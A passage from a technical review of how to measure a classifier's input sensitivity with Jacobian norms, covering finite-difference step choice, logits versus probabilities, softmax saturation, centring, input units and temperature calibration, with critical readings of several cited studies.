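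Both estimates were lower for the noise-trained model in all four tasks. This supports using the perturbation test to detect a large change, but it is only weak evidence of the test's accuracy. The paper shows only the ratio between the two models, so any constant error factor cancels. The change was also probably very large. With noise of 0.08 per pixel, the paper's measure of how far the noise displaces the predicted trajectory fell to between 2% and 9% of its original value. Even a badly biased estimator would probably detect a drop that large.

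The response to a finite disturbance matters in practice. In the same experiments, models trained without noise lost 22 to 75 percentage points of planning success, depending on the task, when the images contained that noise.

### Choosing and checking the step

The best step depends on the network, so each model needs its own sweep:

1. Put the model in evaluation mode and use full 32-bit arithmetic. On recent NVIDIA hardware, PyTorch may run convolutions in TF32, a format with only about three decimal digits of precision, unless the user turns it off.
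2. Run one input twice and confirm that the outputs are identical.
3. Choose 10 to 20 images and draw one direction $v$ for each. Keep these directions for the whole sweep, so that differences between step sizes don't come from new random draws.
4. Compute the central-difference estimate for values of $\sigma$ from 0.000001 to 0.1, with two or three values per factor of ten.
5. Plot the estimates against $\sigma$ on logarithmic axes. Where rounding or leftover randomness dominates, the estimate grows by a factor of about 100 for each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$. Where curvature dominates, it drifts as $\sigma$ grows. Choose a value on the plateau between these ranges.
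6. Compute the exact JVP for the same images and directions, and compare $\|Jv\|^2$ with the finite-difference value. Because $v$ is the same, probe noise doesn't affect the comparison, and a few images are enough.
7. Run the test on the full dataset with the chosen $\sigma$, and report $\sigma$ with the result.

Mikulski and Uhl automate steps 4 to 6. Their program tries about 50 step sizes, compares the estimates from each with exact derivatives, and keeps the step size with the smallest root-mean-square error. They repeat this during training because the best step size changes as the network does. Recalibrating every 4,000 training steps worked as well as recalibrating at every training step, but recalibrating every 10,000 increased the error.

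Exact JVPs also need full precision. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) compares bfloat16 with 32-bit results for image generators with 0.6 billion and 2 billion parameters.

 That comparison found much larger errors in the JVPs than in the network's outputs, so a bfloat16 JVP is a poor reference value.

If a model provides no derivatives, the sweep has to rely on the plateau alone. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (2021) describes a rule by Stepleman and Winarsky for this case. The rule repeatedly shrinks the step and compares consecutive central-difference estimates. The difference between them should keep falling, and the rule selects the last step before it starts to rise.

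The code needs a test on a function with a known derivative. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) provides one, using the softmax of ten logits (two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20) and a step of 0.0001 along $(1, -1, 0, \dots, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The exact spectral norm there is 0.499999996. The paper gives the finite-step ratio as 0.49999995, but a hand calculation gives 0.499999995, so the printed number is probably missing a 9. In 32-bit arithmetic, only about the first three digits of the ratio will be right.

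If the sweep shows no plateau, or the plateau disagrees with the exact JVPs, the result doesn't estimate the Jacobian norm. It can still describe the model's response to noise of the size tested, if the output change is well above the rounding error.

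## Logits, probabilities and softmax saturation

The estimators described so far can be applied to any differentiable output. For a classifier, this is usually the logits or the probabilities, and the choice can reverse which of two models appears more sensitive. Softmax probabilities change quickly with the logits when the top two classes have similar logits, and hardly at all when one logit is much larger than the rest. A model whose logits change sharply with the input can therefore have a tiny probability Jacobian.

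### From the logit Jacobian to the probability Jacobian

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial z_j} = \delta_{ij} - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. In matrix form the softmax derivative is $D = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and the chain rule gives the probability Jacobian:

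$$J_p = \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J .$$

Row $i$ of $J_p$ is $p_i\left(\nabla z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k\right)$. This is the gradient of logit $i$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, multiplied by $p_i$.

With two classes, only the margin $m = z_1 - z_2$ matters. The rows of $J_p$ are $p_1 p_2 \nabla m$ and its negative, so

$$\|J_p\|_F = \sqrt{2}\; p_1 p_2\, \|\nabla m\|, \qquad p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} .$$

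In the two-by-three example, the logits are 5 and 3, so the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, and their product is 0.105. The margin gradient is $(3,2,2) - (2,3,-2) = (1,-1,4)$, which has length $\sqrt{18}$. The Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian is therefore $\sqrt{2} \times 0.105 \times \sqrt{18} = 0.63$, compared with 5.83 for the logit Jacobian.

### Two models with the same decisions

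Suppose a two-class base model has a margin of 2 at some image, and its margin gradient there has length 1. A scaled model is identical except that it multiplies every logit by five, so at that image its margin is 10 and its margin gradient has length 5. The two models choose the same class for every input.

The scaled model is five times as sensitive as the base model when measured by the logit Jacobian. The norm of the probability Jacobian is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.105 \times 1 = 0.148$ for the base model and $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0000454 \times 5 = 0.00032$ for the scaled model, which makes the scaled model about 460 times less sensitive by that measure.

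How far the image must move before the prediction changes is the same for both. A small step of length $\ell$ in the steepest direction lowers the margin by about $\ell\,\|\nabla m\|$, so the first-order distance to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|} = \frac{2}{1} = \frac{10}{5} = 2 .$$

The exact distances are equal too, because the boundary is in the same place. Neither norm alone shows which model is easier to fool. The next section covers dividing out the scale of the logits, for example with a temperature or the margin.

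### The rise and fall of the probability norm

Multiplying the base model's logits by a factor $s$ also multiplies the margin gradient by $s$, but for large $s$ the product $p_1p_2$ shrinks exponentially. As $s$ increases, the probability norm therefore rises at first and then falls toward zero.

| Factor $s$ | Margin | Probability norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.139 |
| 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.158 |
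| 1 | 2 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.00032 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00000003 |

For any two-class model, the peak occurs at a margin of $m \approx 1.54$, the solution of $m \tanh(m/2) = 1$. The peak height is about 0.32 divided by the first-order distance to the boundary.

Softmax saturation matters when comparing checkpoints of one training run. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy loss by enlarging the logits. The input-Jacobian norm of the network's probabilities can then fall by orders of magnitude at most images without any decision changing. The same effect has made some classifiers designed to resist adversarial attacks look robust, because the gradients available to gradient-based attacks were close to zero.

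In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed derivative can be exactly zero. Once the margin $m$ reaches $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$, adding $e^{-m}$ to 1 returns exactly 1, so the program stores the top probability as 1 and $p(1-p)$ as 0. A two-class model with a single sigmoid output then has a zero gradient. A softmax stores the small probability separately, so the other rows of $J_p$ remain accurate, but the top class's row is wrong because it loses its $\nabla z_1$ term and keeps only $-p_2 \nabla z_2$.

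The small probability becomes zero at a margin of about 104, or 87 on hardware that rounds the smallest numbers to zero. Computing a Frobenius norm squares the entries, which halves these thresholds to about 52 and 44 if the entries of the margin gradient are about 1. In bfloat16, the top probability rounds to 1 at a margin of just over 6, which is not unusual for a trained classifier. An average over many images hides these zeros, so they are worth counting.

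### Log-probabilities and the loss

The log-probability Jacobian has rows $\nabla z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$, without the factor $p_i$ that causes the collapse, so only the winning class's row goes to zero as the softmax saturates. With two classes, the Jacobian's norm is $\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2}\,\|\nabla m\|$, which is between 0.71 and 1 times the length of the margin gradient $\nabla m$.

The cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class $y$. Varga and colleagues show that its input gradient is

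$$\nabla_x L = J^\top (p - e_y),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This is a single VJP. With two classes its length is $(1 - p_y)\|\nabla m\|$. It vanishes when the model is confident and right, but not when it is confident and wrong.

The table gives every version for the two models. The logit row assumes that the logits are $m/2$ and $-m/2$.

| Norm or distance | Base model | Scaled model | Scaled relative to base |
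|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 0.707 | 3.54 | 5 times |
| Log-probabilities | 0.889 | 5.00 | 5.6 times |
| Probabilities | 0.148 | 0.00032 | 1/463 |
| Loss, if the prediction is right | 0.119 | 0.00023 | 1/525 |
| Loss, if the prediction is wrong | 0.881 | 5.00 | 5.7 times |
| Distance to the boundary | 2 | 2 | equal |

Computing the loss gradient requires labels, and its average over a test set depends heavily on how many predictions are wrong. A model with more confident errors will look more sensitive even if its logits change no faster with the input.

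Penalizing the loss gradient during training goes back to Drucker and LeCun's "double backpropagation" of 1991. Varga and colleagues compared this penalty with the random-probe penalty on logits described earlier, using 2,000 training images. On MNIST, the loss-gradient penalty gave 97.89% test accuracy and the logit penalty 97.79%, against 97.39% with neither. On CIFAR-10, the logit penalty did better, with 59.24% against 57.45% for the loss-gradient penalty and 55.63% with neither. The loss-gradient penalty shrinks as the network fits its training data, and Varga and colleagues found its weight harder to tune, with a best value of 50 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10.

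### What the bound of one half can tell

The softmax can't amplify a change in the logits. Nair proved in 2025 that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm with $p \ge 1$, although many papers assume it is 1. Yudin and colleagues had already obtained the upper bound of 1/2 for the Euclidean norm.

The proof is short. The absolute values in row $i$ of $D$ add up to

$$p_i(1 - p_i) + p_i \sum_{j \ne i} p_j = 2p_i(1 - p_i) \le \tfrac12 .$$

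$D$ is symmetric, so its absolute column sums equal its absolute row sums. The spectral norm is at most the square root of the product of the largest absolute row sum and the largest absolute column sum, so it is at most 1/2. With two classes, the norm equals 1/2 when both probabilities are 1/2. With more classes, it approaches 1/2 as two probabilities tend to 1/2 and the rest tend to zero, but it never reaches 1/2 because a softmax never produces an exact zero.

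The Jacobian of the probabilities, $J_p$, therefore satisfies $\|J_p\| \le \tfrac12 \|J\|$ in both the Frobenius and spectral norms, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. Halving an upper bound on the logits' sensitivity gives an upper bound for the probabilities.

The inequality doesn't help to compare two models by their probability norms. There is no corresponding lower bound, because saturation can make $\|J_p\|$ as small as one likes. For the scaled model the bound allows a probability norm of 1.77, which is 5,500 times the actual value, and it wrongly suggests that the scaled model's probabilities are the more sensitive ones. The row sum itself is more useful, since it applies at a particular input. When the top probability is at least 1/2, it gives

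$$\|J_p\| \le 2p_{\max}(1 - p_{\max})\,\|J\| ,$$

which is exact for both models in the example.

Nair also tried random perturbations of the logits of ResNet-50 on 25,000 images and found that the largest ratio of output change to input change stayed well below 1/2. Confident predictions could explain this, but so could the random directions. With 1,000 classes, even logits at the most sensitive point would typically give a ratio of only $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$, because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to the most sensitive direction. The attention scores of GPT-2, a language model, gave ratios up to 0.4999. A token near the start of a text has only two or three scores, so a random direction is often close to the most sensitive one.

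### Centring the logits

The logit Jacobian avoids saturation, but it can change even when the predicted probabilities don't. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{h(x)}$, which leaves every probability unchanged but adds $\nabla h$ to each row of $J$. In the two-by-three example, adding $100x_1$ to both logits raises the Frobenius norm from 5.83 to 145.

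The remedy is to subtract the mean logit before differentiating:

$$\tilde z_i = z_i - \frac{1}{C}\sum_k z_k .$$

Let $\bar g$ be the average of the $C$ logit gradients. The squared norm then splits into a part that can affect predictions and a part that can't:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i \|\nabla z_i - \bar g\|^2}_{\text{centred}} + \underbrace{C\,\|\bar g\|^2}_{\text{common shift}} .$$

In the two-by-three example $\bar g = (2.5, 2.5, 0)$, so the common shift accounts for $2 \times 12.5 = 25$ of the total of 34 and the centred part for the other 9. The direction with the largest singular value, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, raises both logits equally, so a step along it has no first-order effect on the probabilities, even though this direction gives the spectral norm of 5. Centring reduces the spectral norm to 3.

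The centred norm also has a direct interpretation in terms of margins, since its square equals

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i<j} \|\nabla z_i - \nabla z_j\|^2 ,$$

the sum over all pairs of classes of the squared gradient of the difference between their logits, divided by $C$. In the example this is $18/2 = 9$.

Centring works with every estimator in the earlier sections. For output-side probes, we subtract the mean of each probe vector's components from every component before the backward pass. For JVPs and perturbation tests, we do the same to the output change. Neither subtraction requires another pass through the network.

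The effect of centring depends on the number of classes. If an untrained network's output weights are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the common shift accounts on average for $1/C$ of the squared norm, which is 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for 1,000. Cross-entropy training doesn't directly change the shift, because the components of the logit gradient $p - e_y$ sum to zero and plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the output layer's weight rows unchanged. The shift's share is probably small in most classifiers with many classes, but the loss doesn't prevent it from being large. Centring doesn't remove the effect of scale, so the scaled model is still five times as sensitive as the base model after centring.

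### The evidence for probabilities

The theory shows that the two norms can disagree, but not which better predicts performance on new data. The correlation that Novak and colleagues found for the probability Jacobian comes largely from one experiment. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks had widths from 1 to 65,536 units, depths from 2 to 65 layers, and random combinations of five activation functions, five optimizers and several other settings. They analyzed only the networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, to separate generalization from the ability to learn.

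They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect, such as whether the training labels were true or random, or whether each step used a small batch or the whole dataset. For each factor, the setting that generalized better also tended to have the lower average norm. The design is broad and supports the probability norm well. But their footnote on the weaker logit norm is marked "not shown", so a reader can't tell how large the difference was or whether centring would have changed it.

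On individual test images the picture was less tidy. Images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but so were some with the tiny norms mentioned earlier. The paper's appendix explains this with an approximate bound. Let $M$ be the mean squared length of a single logit's gradient. Then

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}\,M}\;\, p_y(1-p_y) \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla p_y\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{2M}\;\, p_y(1-p_y) .$$

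Both sides peak at $p_y = 1/2$, where the loss is 0.69, and fall towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 0 or 1. At a loss of 10, where the model is confidently wrong, they are 5,500 times smaller than at the peak.

The derivation squares a weighted sum of logit gradients but drops the cross terms, as if all the gradients were perpendicular. If the gradients have equal lengths and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the true norm is $\sqrt{1-c}$ times the stated one. For ten gradients spread as evenly as possible, the correction is only 5%. It can be much larger when the gradients share a large common component. At $c = 0.9$, for example, the true norm is about a third of the stated one.

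The appendix also approximates the norm of the whole probability Jacobian by assuming that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally. With ten classes, that formula stays close to $0.3\sqrt{M}$ for every loss above 0.69, so it can't explain the tiny norms. Those occur when a single wrong class takes nearly all the probability, which makes the whole norm about $0.00009\sqrt{M}$ at a loss of 10. For a single image, a small probability norm indicates confidence, whether or not the prediction is right.

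### The evidence for logits

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, used this weakness to argue for the logits. They added Gaussian noise to images and measured the variance $S$ of the resulting change in the output. They compared how well $S$ and the Jacobian norm predict the test loss, computing each measure both before and after the softmax. The networks were convolutional classifiers trained on CIFAR-10: VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

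| Measure | Correlation with test loss | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm, probabilities | 0.116 | 1.166 |
| Jacobian norm, logits | 0.414 | 1.165 |
| $S$, probabilities | 0.381 | 0.086 |
| $S$, logits | 0.648 | 0.085 |

The logits did better with both measures, the reverse of what Novak and colleagues found. The paper doesn't give the number of networks behind the correlations, but its appendix lists five widths for each of the four architectures, which would make 20. With 20 networks, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.414 runs from about −0.03 to 0.72. The ranking is uncertain because this interval contains the other three values.

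In the timings, $S$ is nearly 14 times faster to compute than the Jacobian norm, probably because the exact Jacobian needs ten backward passes. A random-probe estimate with one backward pass per image would remove most of that advantage.

### What equation 2 measures

The definition of $S$ has a more serious problem. Equation 2 of the paper by Forouzesh and colleagues is, for a single network,

$$S = \mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \left(z_k(x + \varepsilon) - z_k(x)\right)\right],$$

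where $K$ is the number of classes. It averages the changes in the logits first and takes the variance afterwards. For small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per input, the result is $\sigma^2$ times the mean of $\|\bar g\|^2$ over the images. This is the common shift, the only part of the logit Jacobian that has no effect on any prediction, and centring the logits would make $S$ exactly zero. So would any two-class model with logits $m/2$ and $-m/2$, however steep the margin.

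When applied after the softmax, the formula gives zero for every network, because the probabilities always sum to one and their changes cancel. The formula also appears this way in an appendix caption. The table lists a correlation of 0.381 for this version, but correlation is undefined for a quantity that is always zero. Either the program computed something else, or the 0.381 is a correlation with rounding error.

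The rest of the paper doesn't settle which quantity the table contains, and only the code that produced it could. The appendix on experimental details describes the same order in words, averaging over the ten outputs before taking the variance, and the derivations start from the same expression. Forouzesh and colleagues repeat both the equation and the table in the 2021 conference version. But the caption describes the probability version as approximately the noise variance times the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. If the norm were squared, that would be right for the sum of the variances of the individual outputs.

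One derivation in the appendix assumes that the noise in different outputs is independent. Averaging the outputs before taking the variance then only divides the sum of their variances by $K^2$, so $S$ is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm. The independence assumption is reasonable on average for untrained networks with independent output weights, but there is no reason to expect it to hold after training. In the two-by-three example, the printed formula gives $12.5\,\sigma^2$, whereas independence would give $34\sigma^2/4 = 8.5\,\sigma^2$.

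$S$ might have some predictive value even as printed. If training barely changes the average row of the output weights, that row acts as a fixed random projection of the last hidden layer. $S$ then measures how strongly the projected features respond to noise, which probably increases with the overall scale of the network. The argument is only approximate here because the networks were trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately and so doesn't keep the average row fixed.

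### Penalizing logits or probabilities

Varga and colleagues also preferred logits, but for training penalties. Using 2,000 MNIST images and ten runs per method, they compared three penalties:

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit Jacobian, one random probe | 97.79% | 0.12 |
| Logit Jacobian, exact | 97.76% | 0.13 |
| Probability Jacobian, exact | 97.63% | 0.15 |

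Only the first and last rows differ by a statistically significant amount, and they differ in the estimator as well as the output. The two exact penalties differ only in the output, and the gap of 0.13 percentage points between them isn't significant. In a separate comparison over several training-set sizes, the probability penalty did consistently worse than the random-probe logit penalty, the loss-gradient penalty and a penalty on confident predictions. This supports their preference, though this comparison also leaves out the exact logit penalty.

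They suggest that gradients shrink as they pass through the softmax, which weakens the training signal. Another possible explanation is that the probability norm rises and then falls as the logits grow. Once an image's margin exceeds 1.54, the network can lower a penalty on this norm by enlarging its logits, without making the margin flatter relative to its size. A penalty on the logit Jacobian prevents this, because larger logits increase it. Under either explanation, a better training penalty isn't necessarily a better way to compare trained models.

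### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict probably comes from what each study tried to predict. Novak and colleagues predicted the gap between training and test accuracy, which doesn't change when all logits are multiplied by five. Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the test cross-entropy, which the same scaling can change. For a prediction that is wrong by a margin of 2, the scaling raises the loss from 2.13 to 10.0. A measure that grows with the logits therefore has an advantage in predicting the loss, whether or not it also predicts accuracy.

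Forouzesh and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a classifier's outputs by $\alpha$ divides the loss by about $\alpha$ and $S$ by $\alpha^2$, and leaves accuracy unchanged. A change of scale alone would therefore produce the relation they derive, in which the loss is proportional to $\sqrt{S}$. Their most impressive correlation, 0.97, comes from a plot with logarithmic axes that run to about 40 for $S$ and 20 for the loss, and many of the networks in it started from very large random weights. Differences in logit scale could account for much of this correlation.

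The strongest evidence for this explanation is in their appendix. They computed correlations before and after temperature scaling for fully connected and convolutional networks trained on part of MNIST. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number chosen to make a network's confidence match its accuracy.

| Correlation between | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ and test loss | 0.958 | 0.841 |
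| $S$ and classification error | −0.757 | 0.087 |
| Test loss and classification error | −0.797 | 0.137 |

Before scaling, the networks with higher $S$ tended to make fewer errors, although they had higher losses. After scaling, $S$ had almost no relation to accuracy.

Saturation also distorts Novak and colleagues' average less than it distorts the sensitivity measured at a single image. For example, suppose the test images for the base and scaled models are spread evenly from 10 units on one side of the decision boundary to 10 units on the other, with the same margin gradient everywhere.

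| Probability norm over the test set | Base model | Scaled model |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0094 | 0.0000000001 |
| Mean | 0.0707 | 0.0707 |
| Root mean square | 0.129 | 0.289 |

The median falls by a factor of about 100 million, the mean stays the same, and the root mean square more than doubles. Scaling narrows the band of images with unsaturated probabilities by a factor of five, but makes the norms inside it five times as large, so the mean doesn't change. When the logits are large, it tends to

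$$\sqrt{2} \times (\text{share of test images per unit of distance at the boundary}) .$$

So the mean depends mainly on images close to a decision boundary, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong. This would explain why the mean predicted the accuracy gap in Novak and colleagues' experiments, and why it might predict a scale-dependent loss badly. The mean is also noisier for confident models because fewer images contribute most of it. In the scaled model, 90% of the mean comes from the nearest 6% of images, while in the base model it comes from the nearest 29%.

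Other differences between the two studies could matter. One used fully connected networks without biases, and the other used mostly convolutional networks with batch normalization. The noise used to measure $S$ had a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, which gives a total length of about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, so $S$ reflects a finite step rather than a derivative. Squaring a measure or taking its logarithm also changes its Pearson correlation, the kind used in the table of four measures. Separating these explanations would require testing both the centred logit norm and the probability norm against accuracy and loss on the same set of networks, which neither study reports.

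## Input units, output scale and scale-free measures

Two networks that assign every image the same probabilities can have Jacobian norms that differ by a factor of 64 if one takes pixels from 0 to 255 and the other takes standardized pixels. Image resolution, logit scale and the number of classes can also change the norm without changing how well a network classifies. A comparison therefore needs either common units or a measure in which the units cancel. Every measure whose units cancel divides by some other quantity, so it also depends on that quantity.

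### Pixel units and standardization

Standardization subtracts a mean $\mu_j$ from each input and divides by a standard deviation $s_j$, so the network receives $x'_j = (x_j - \mu_j)/s_j$. Since $x_j = \mu_j + s_j x'_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x'_j} = s_j \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}, \qquad J' = J\,\mathrm{diag}(s).$$

Subtracting the mean from the inputs does not change the Jacobian. In CIFAR-10, each colour channel has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of one classifier in three sets of units, with noise of 1% of the pixel range.

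| Input units | Jacobian norm | Noise per pixel | Change in the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 255 | 0.039 | 2.55 | 0.1 |
| Standardized | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The change in the logits (the noise times the norm) is the same in every row because the network and the disturbance are the same.

A program that differentiates with respect to the network's input array usually returns the gradient in standardized units. Dividing each channel's part of the gradient by that channel's $s$ converts it to pixel units. The conversion matters when comparing pretrained models, because some take pixels scaled from −1 to 1 ($s = 0.5$) and others take pixels standardized with ImageNet's channel standard deviations of about 0.225. Even if two such models computed the same function of the original image, their unconverted gradient norms would differ by a factor of 2.2.

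Colour channels have similar standard deviations, so for images the conversion scales every column of $J$ by nearly the same factor. For other data it can change which inputs contribute most to the norm. In the two-by-three example, the squared column lengths of $J$ are 13, 13 and 8. If the third input is a distance in metres, switching to centimetres divides its column by 100 and lowers the Frobenius norm from 5.83 to 5.10. Switching to kilometres multiplies the column by 1,000 and raises the norm to 2,828, almost all of it from that input.

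*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp and Carbonell, 2018) reports an experiment on whether input scale necessarily affects performance. The inputs of a five-layer network were multiplied by various constants, and the network was retrained from the same starting point each time. Batch normalization after the first layer cancelled the constant, so training was identical in every run and the test error stayed at 13%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, however, was divided by the constant.

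### Image resolution

A classifier $f$ for 32-by-32 images can be turned into a classifier $g$ for 64-by-64 images by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels and passing the result to $f$. If a 32-by-32 image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block, $g$ gives the same logits for the enlarged image as $f$ gives for the original.

Let $P$ be the averaging matrix, so that $J_g = J_f P$. Each row of $P$ has four entries of 1/4, and no two rows share a pixel, so $PP^\top = \tfrac14 I$ and

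$$\|J_g\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(J_f P P^\top J_f^\top) = \tfrac14 \|J_f\|_F^2 .$$

The Jacobian of $g$ has half the norm of the Jacobian of $f$, and each singular value is also halved. The enlarged image contains each pixel value four times, so the input norm doubles. The product of Jacobian norm and input norm is therefore unchanged.

Whether $g$ is less sensitive than $f$ depends on the disturbance. Independent noise in each pixel partly cancels when $g$ averages four pixels, which halves its effect on the logits. A shadow that darkens whole blocks changes the logits of $f$ and $g$ equally.

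A network trained at the higher resolution needn't weight neighbouring pixels equally. In a similar experiment on a set of waveform measurements, Philipp and Carbonell gave a network $c$ copies of every input and drew new first-layer weights at $1/\sqrt{c}$ of the usual size. Test error barely changed. The gradient norm also stayed about the same, whereas averaging the copies would have reduced it by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, because independent weights also respond to differences between the copies. The copies are always equal in the data, so this extra sensitivity never affects a prediction. The input norm still grows by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, so the product of Jacobian norm and input norm grows too. This product is therefore unaffected by resolution for a network that pools, but not for every network.

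### The number of classes

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared lengths of the logit gradients. If each of the $C$ logit gradients has length $g$, the Frobenius norm is $g\sqrt{C}$, so a 1,000-class network looks ten times as sensitive as a ten-class one. Dividing by $\sqrt{C}$ gives the root-mean-square gradient length across logits. For centred logits, $\sqrt{C-1}$ is the better divisor, because centring removes one of the $C$ independent output directions.

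The spectral norm does not scale with the number of logits, $C$, in a fixed way. If every logit gradient has length $g$, the norm is $g$ when the gradients are all perpendicular to each other and $g\sqrt{C}$ when they are all identical.

The noise response $S$ of Forouzesh and colleagues moves the other way. For untrained ReLU networks with standard normal weights, they derive

$$S = \frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{M} \sigma^2 ,$$

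where $D$ is the number of inputs, $K$ the number of classes, $M$ the number of hidden layers and $H$ their width. Going from 10 to 100 classes divides $S$ by ten, because $S$ averages the logits before taking the variance. Under the same assumptions the squared Frobenius norm becomes ten times larger. Neither change says anything about how easily noise can alter a prediction, since that depends mostly on the few classes with the highest logits.

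### Why cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the logits

Suppose we multiply all the logits for one training example by a factor $s$. The cross-entropy loss and its derivative are

$$L(s) = -s z_y + \log \sum_k e^{s z_k}, \qquad \frac{dL}{ds} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y .$$

The sum is a weighted average of the logits, so it is smaller than the largest one. If the correct class has the largest logit, the derivative is negative for every $s$, and scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, no finite scale minimizes the training loss, and training can keep lowering it just by enlarging the weights of the last layer.

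The growth slows as the loss shrinks. In a model with one weight $w$ and one training example whose margin is $w$, gradient descent gives $dw/dt = 1/(1+e^w)$, so $w$ grows roughly as $\ln t$. With a learning rate of 1, the margin is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The Jacobian norm grows with the margin, so it depends partly on how long the model was trained. Weight decay, early stopping and label smoothing (training towards targets slightly below 100%) all limit the growth.

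Networks with equal accuracy can have quite different logit scales. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without label smoothing, and both were about 93% accurate. The ordinary network's average confidence was 4.7 percentage points above its accuracy, while the label-smoothed network's was 4.8 points below.

### The Jacobian after temperature calibration

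Temperature scaling corrects such mismatches after training. It divides all logits by the number $T^*$ that minimizes cross-entropy on held-out labelled examples. The calibrated Jacobian is $J/T^*$. If one model's logits are five times another's, its $T^*$ is also five times as large, and the two calibrated Jacobians are equal.

For example, suppose a two-class model has a margin of size 2 on every validation example and is right on 95% of them. The loss is lowest when the top probability equals the accuracy, so the calibrated margin is

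$$\frac{2}{T^*} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94 ,$$

which gives $T^* = 0.68$. A copy with logits five times as large gets $T^* = 3.4$ and the same calibrated margin.

The calibrated norm depends on accuracy, however. If the model were right on 99% of the examples, with the same margins and gradients, its calibrated margin would be $\ln 99 = 4.60$ and its calibrated norm would be 56% higher. The more accurate model would look more sensitive, even though the first-order distance to its decision boundary would be the same. If the model gets every validation example right, $T^*$ tends to zero and the calibrated norm diverges. The method also needs labels, and $T^*$ depends on the validation set.

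Removing the logit scale does not guarantee a useful predictor either. In the MNIST experiment by Forouzesh and colleagues described in the previous section, temperature scaling eliminated a misleading relation between $S$ and classification error but did not produce a useful one.

### Temperature and the Lipschitz constant

Chiron and colleagues set out an equivalence between temperature and the Lipschitz constant. If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing its logits by $T$ gives a network with constant $L/T$. The margin $M$ shrinks by the same factor, so the guaranteed robust radius proved by Tsuzuku and colleagues doesn't change:

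$$\frac{M/T}{\sqrt2\,(L/T)} = \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence, but it doesn't make the network more robust to input perturbations. A lower Lipschitz constant is evidence of robustness only if the margins haven't shrunk in proportion.

The equivalence holds for a trained network but not during training. Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different upper limits enforced on $L$.

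| Limit on $L$ | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | −23.0 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | −13.5 | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | −3.2 | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | +1.5 | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | +5.5 | 32.8% |

*The attack can change each image by a total length of up to 0.5.*

Raising the limit from 1 to 32 increased accuracy by 24 percentage points, whereas a temperature never changes which class has the largest logit. Calibration was best in networks trained with a limit of about 32, but the best correction after training for the network with a limit of 1 was to multiply its logits by only 1.85. Chiron and colleagues attribute the difference between 32 and 1.85 mainly to that network's low accuracy, which justifies less confidence. This agrees with the two-class calculation above, where lower accuracy means a smaller calibrated margin.

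After each epoch (a full pass through the training data), the LiST training method fits the temperature $T^*$ and divides the limit on $L$ by it. On CIFAR-10, the limit settled near 35, with a spread of less than 3% across starting values from 0.01 to 10. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, it settled at 5.2. Well-calibrated networks therefore have no standard level of sensitivity, even for a single task and architecture.

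### Relative sensitivity

Relative sensitivity compares proportional changes in the output with proportional changes in the input:

$$R = \frac{\|J\|\,\|x\|}{\|f(x)\|} .$$

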